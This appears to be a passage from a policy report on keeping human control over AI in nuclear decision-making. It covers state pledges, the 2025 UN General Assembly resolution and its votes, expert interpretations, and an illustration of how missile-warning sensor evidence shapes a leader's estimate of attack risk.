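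Some promises also cover the information that leaders receive. Shanahan quotes a 2022 paper in which France, Britain and the United States promise human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include missile warning, though the paper doesn't mention AI. An early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI had similar language, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

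The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) demands human control and oversight until countries have eliminated all nuclear weapons. According to Ballawar, it lists automation bias, technical faults, cyberattacks and shorter decision times among the risks, asks governments to publish their policies, and accepts that AI may be useful for verification and monitoring.

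The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the resolution in 2025 by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

| State | Vote in the General Assembly, 1 December 2025 |
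|---|---|
| India | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Abstained |
| North Korea | Against |
| Iran | Not among the nine against |

The other eight votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. They wrote in January 2026 that the subject was on the First Committee's agenda again that year.

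These votes are poor evidence of what each government plans to do with AI. France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution after promising human control themselves. Ballawar, who used to work with India's foreign ministry, thinks India abstained because it wants rules that every state helped write and that apply equally to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This fits India's usual position, but it is one writer's interpretation. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious step and argues that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit its effect.

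Pressure from states without nuclear weapons has continued. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of these weapons at the end of a conference in December 2026. The nuclear powers did not attend.

A promise of human control is worth having because a person can refuse to launch, unlike a fully automatic system. But it doesn't cover the evidence that person relies on. Shanahan warns that the consensus on human control draws attention away from the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide.

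Suppose two governments keep this promise in full during a crisis in which the chance of an attack is one in a thousand. In each country, a radar reports the same false missile, and an experienced officer briefs a leader who wants to avoid a war. The first government also has an infrared satellite with a clear view of the launch area, and the satellite detects nothing. With the same illustrative sensors as before, its leader faces an 8 percent chance that the attack is real. The second government has no satellite, so its leader faces a 47 percent chance. That leader can still decide to wait for an explosion, but care and good judgement cannot replace the satellite's evidence.
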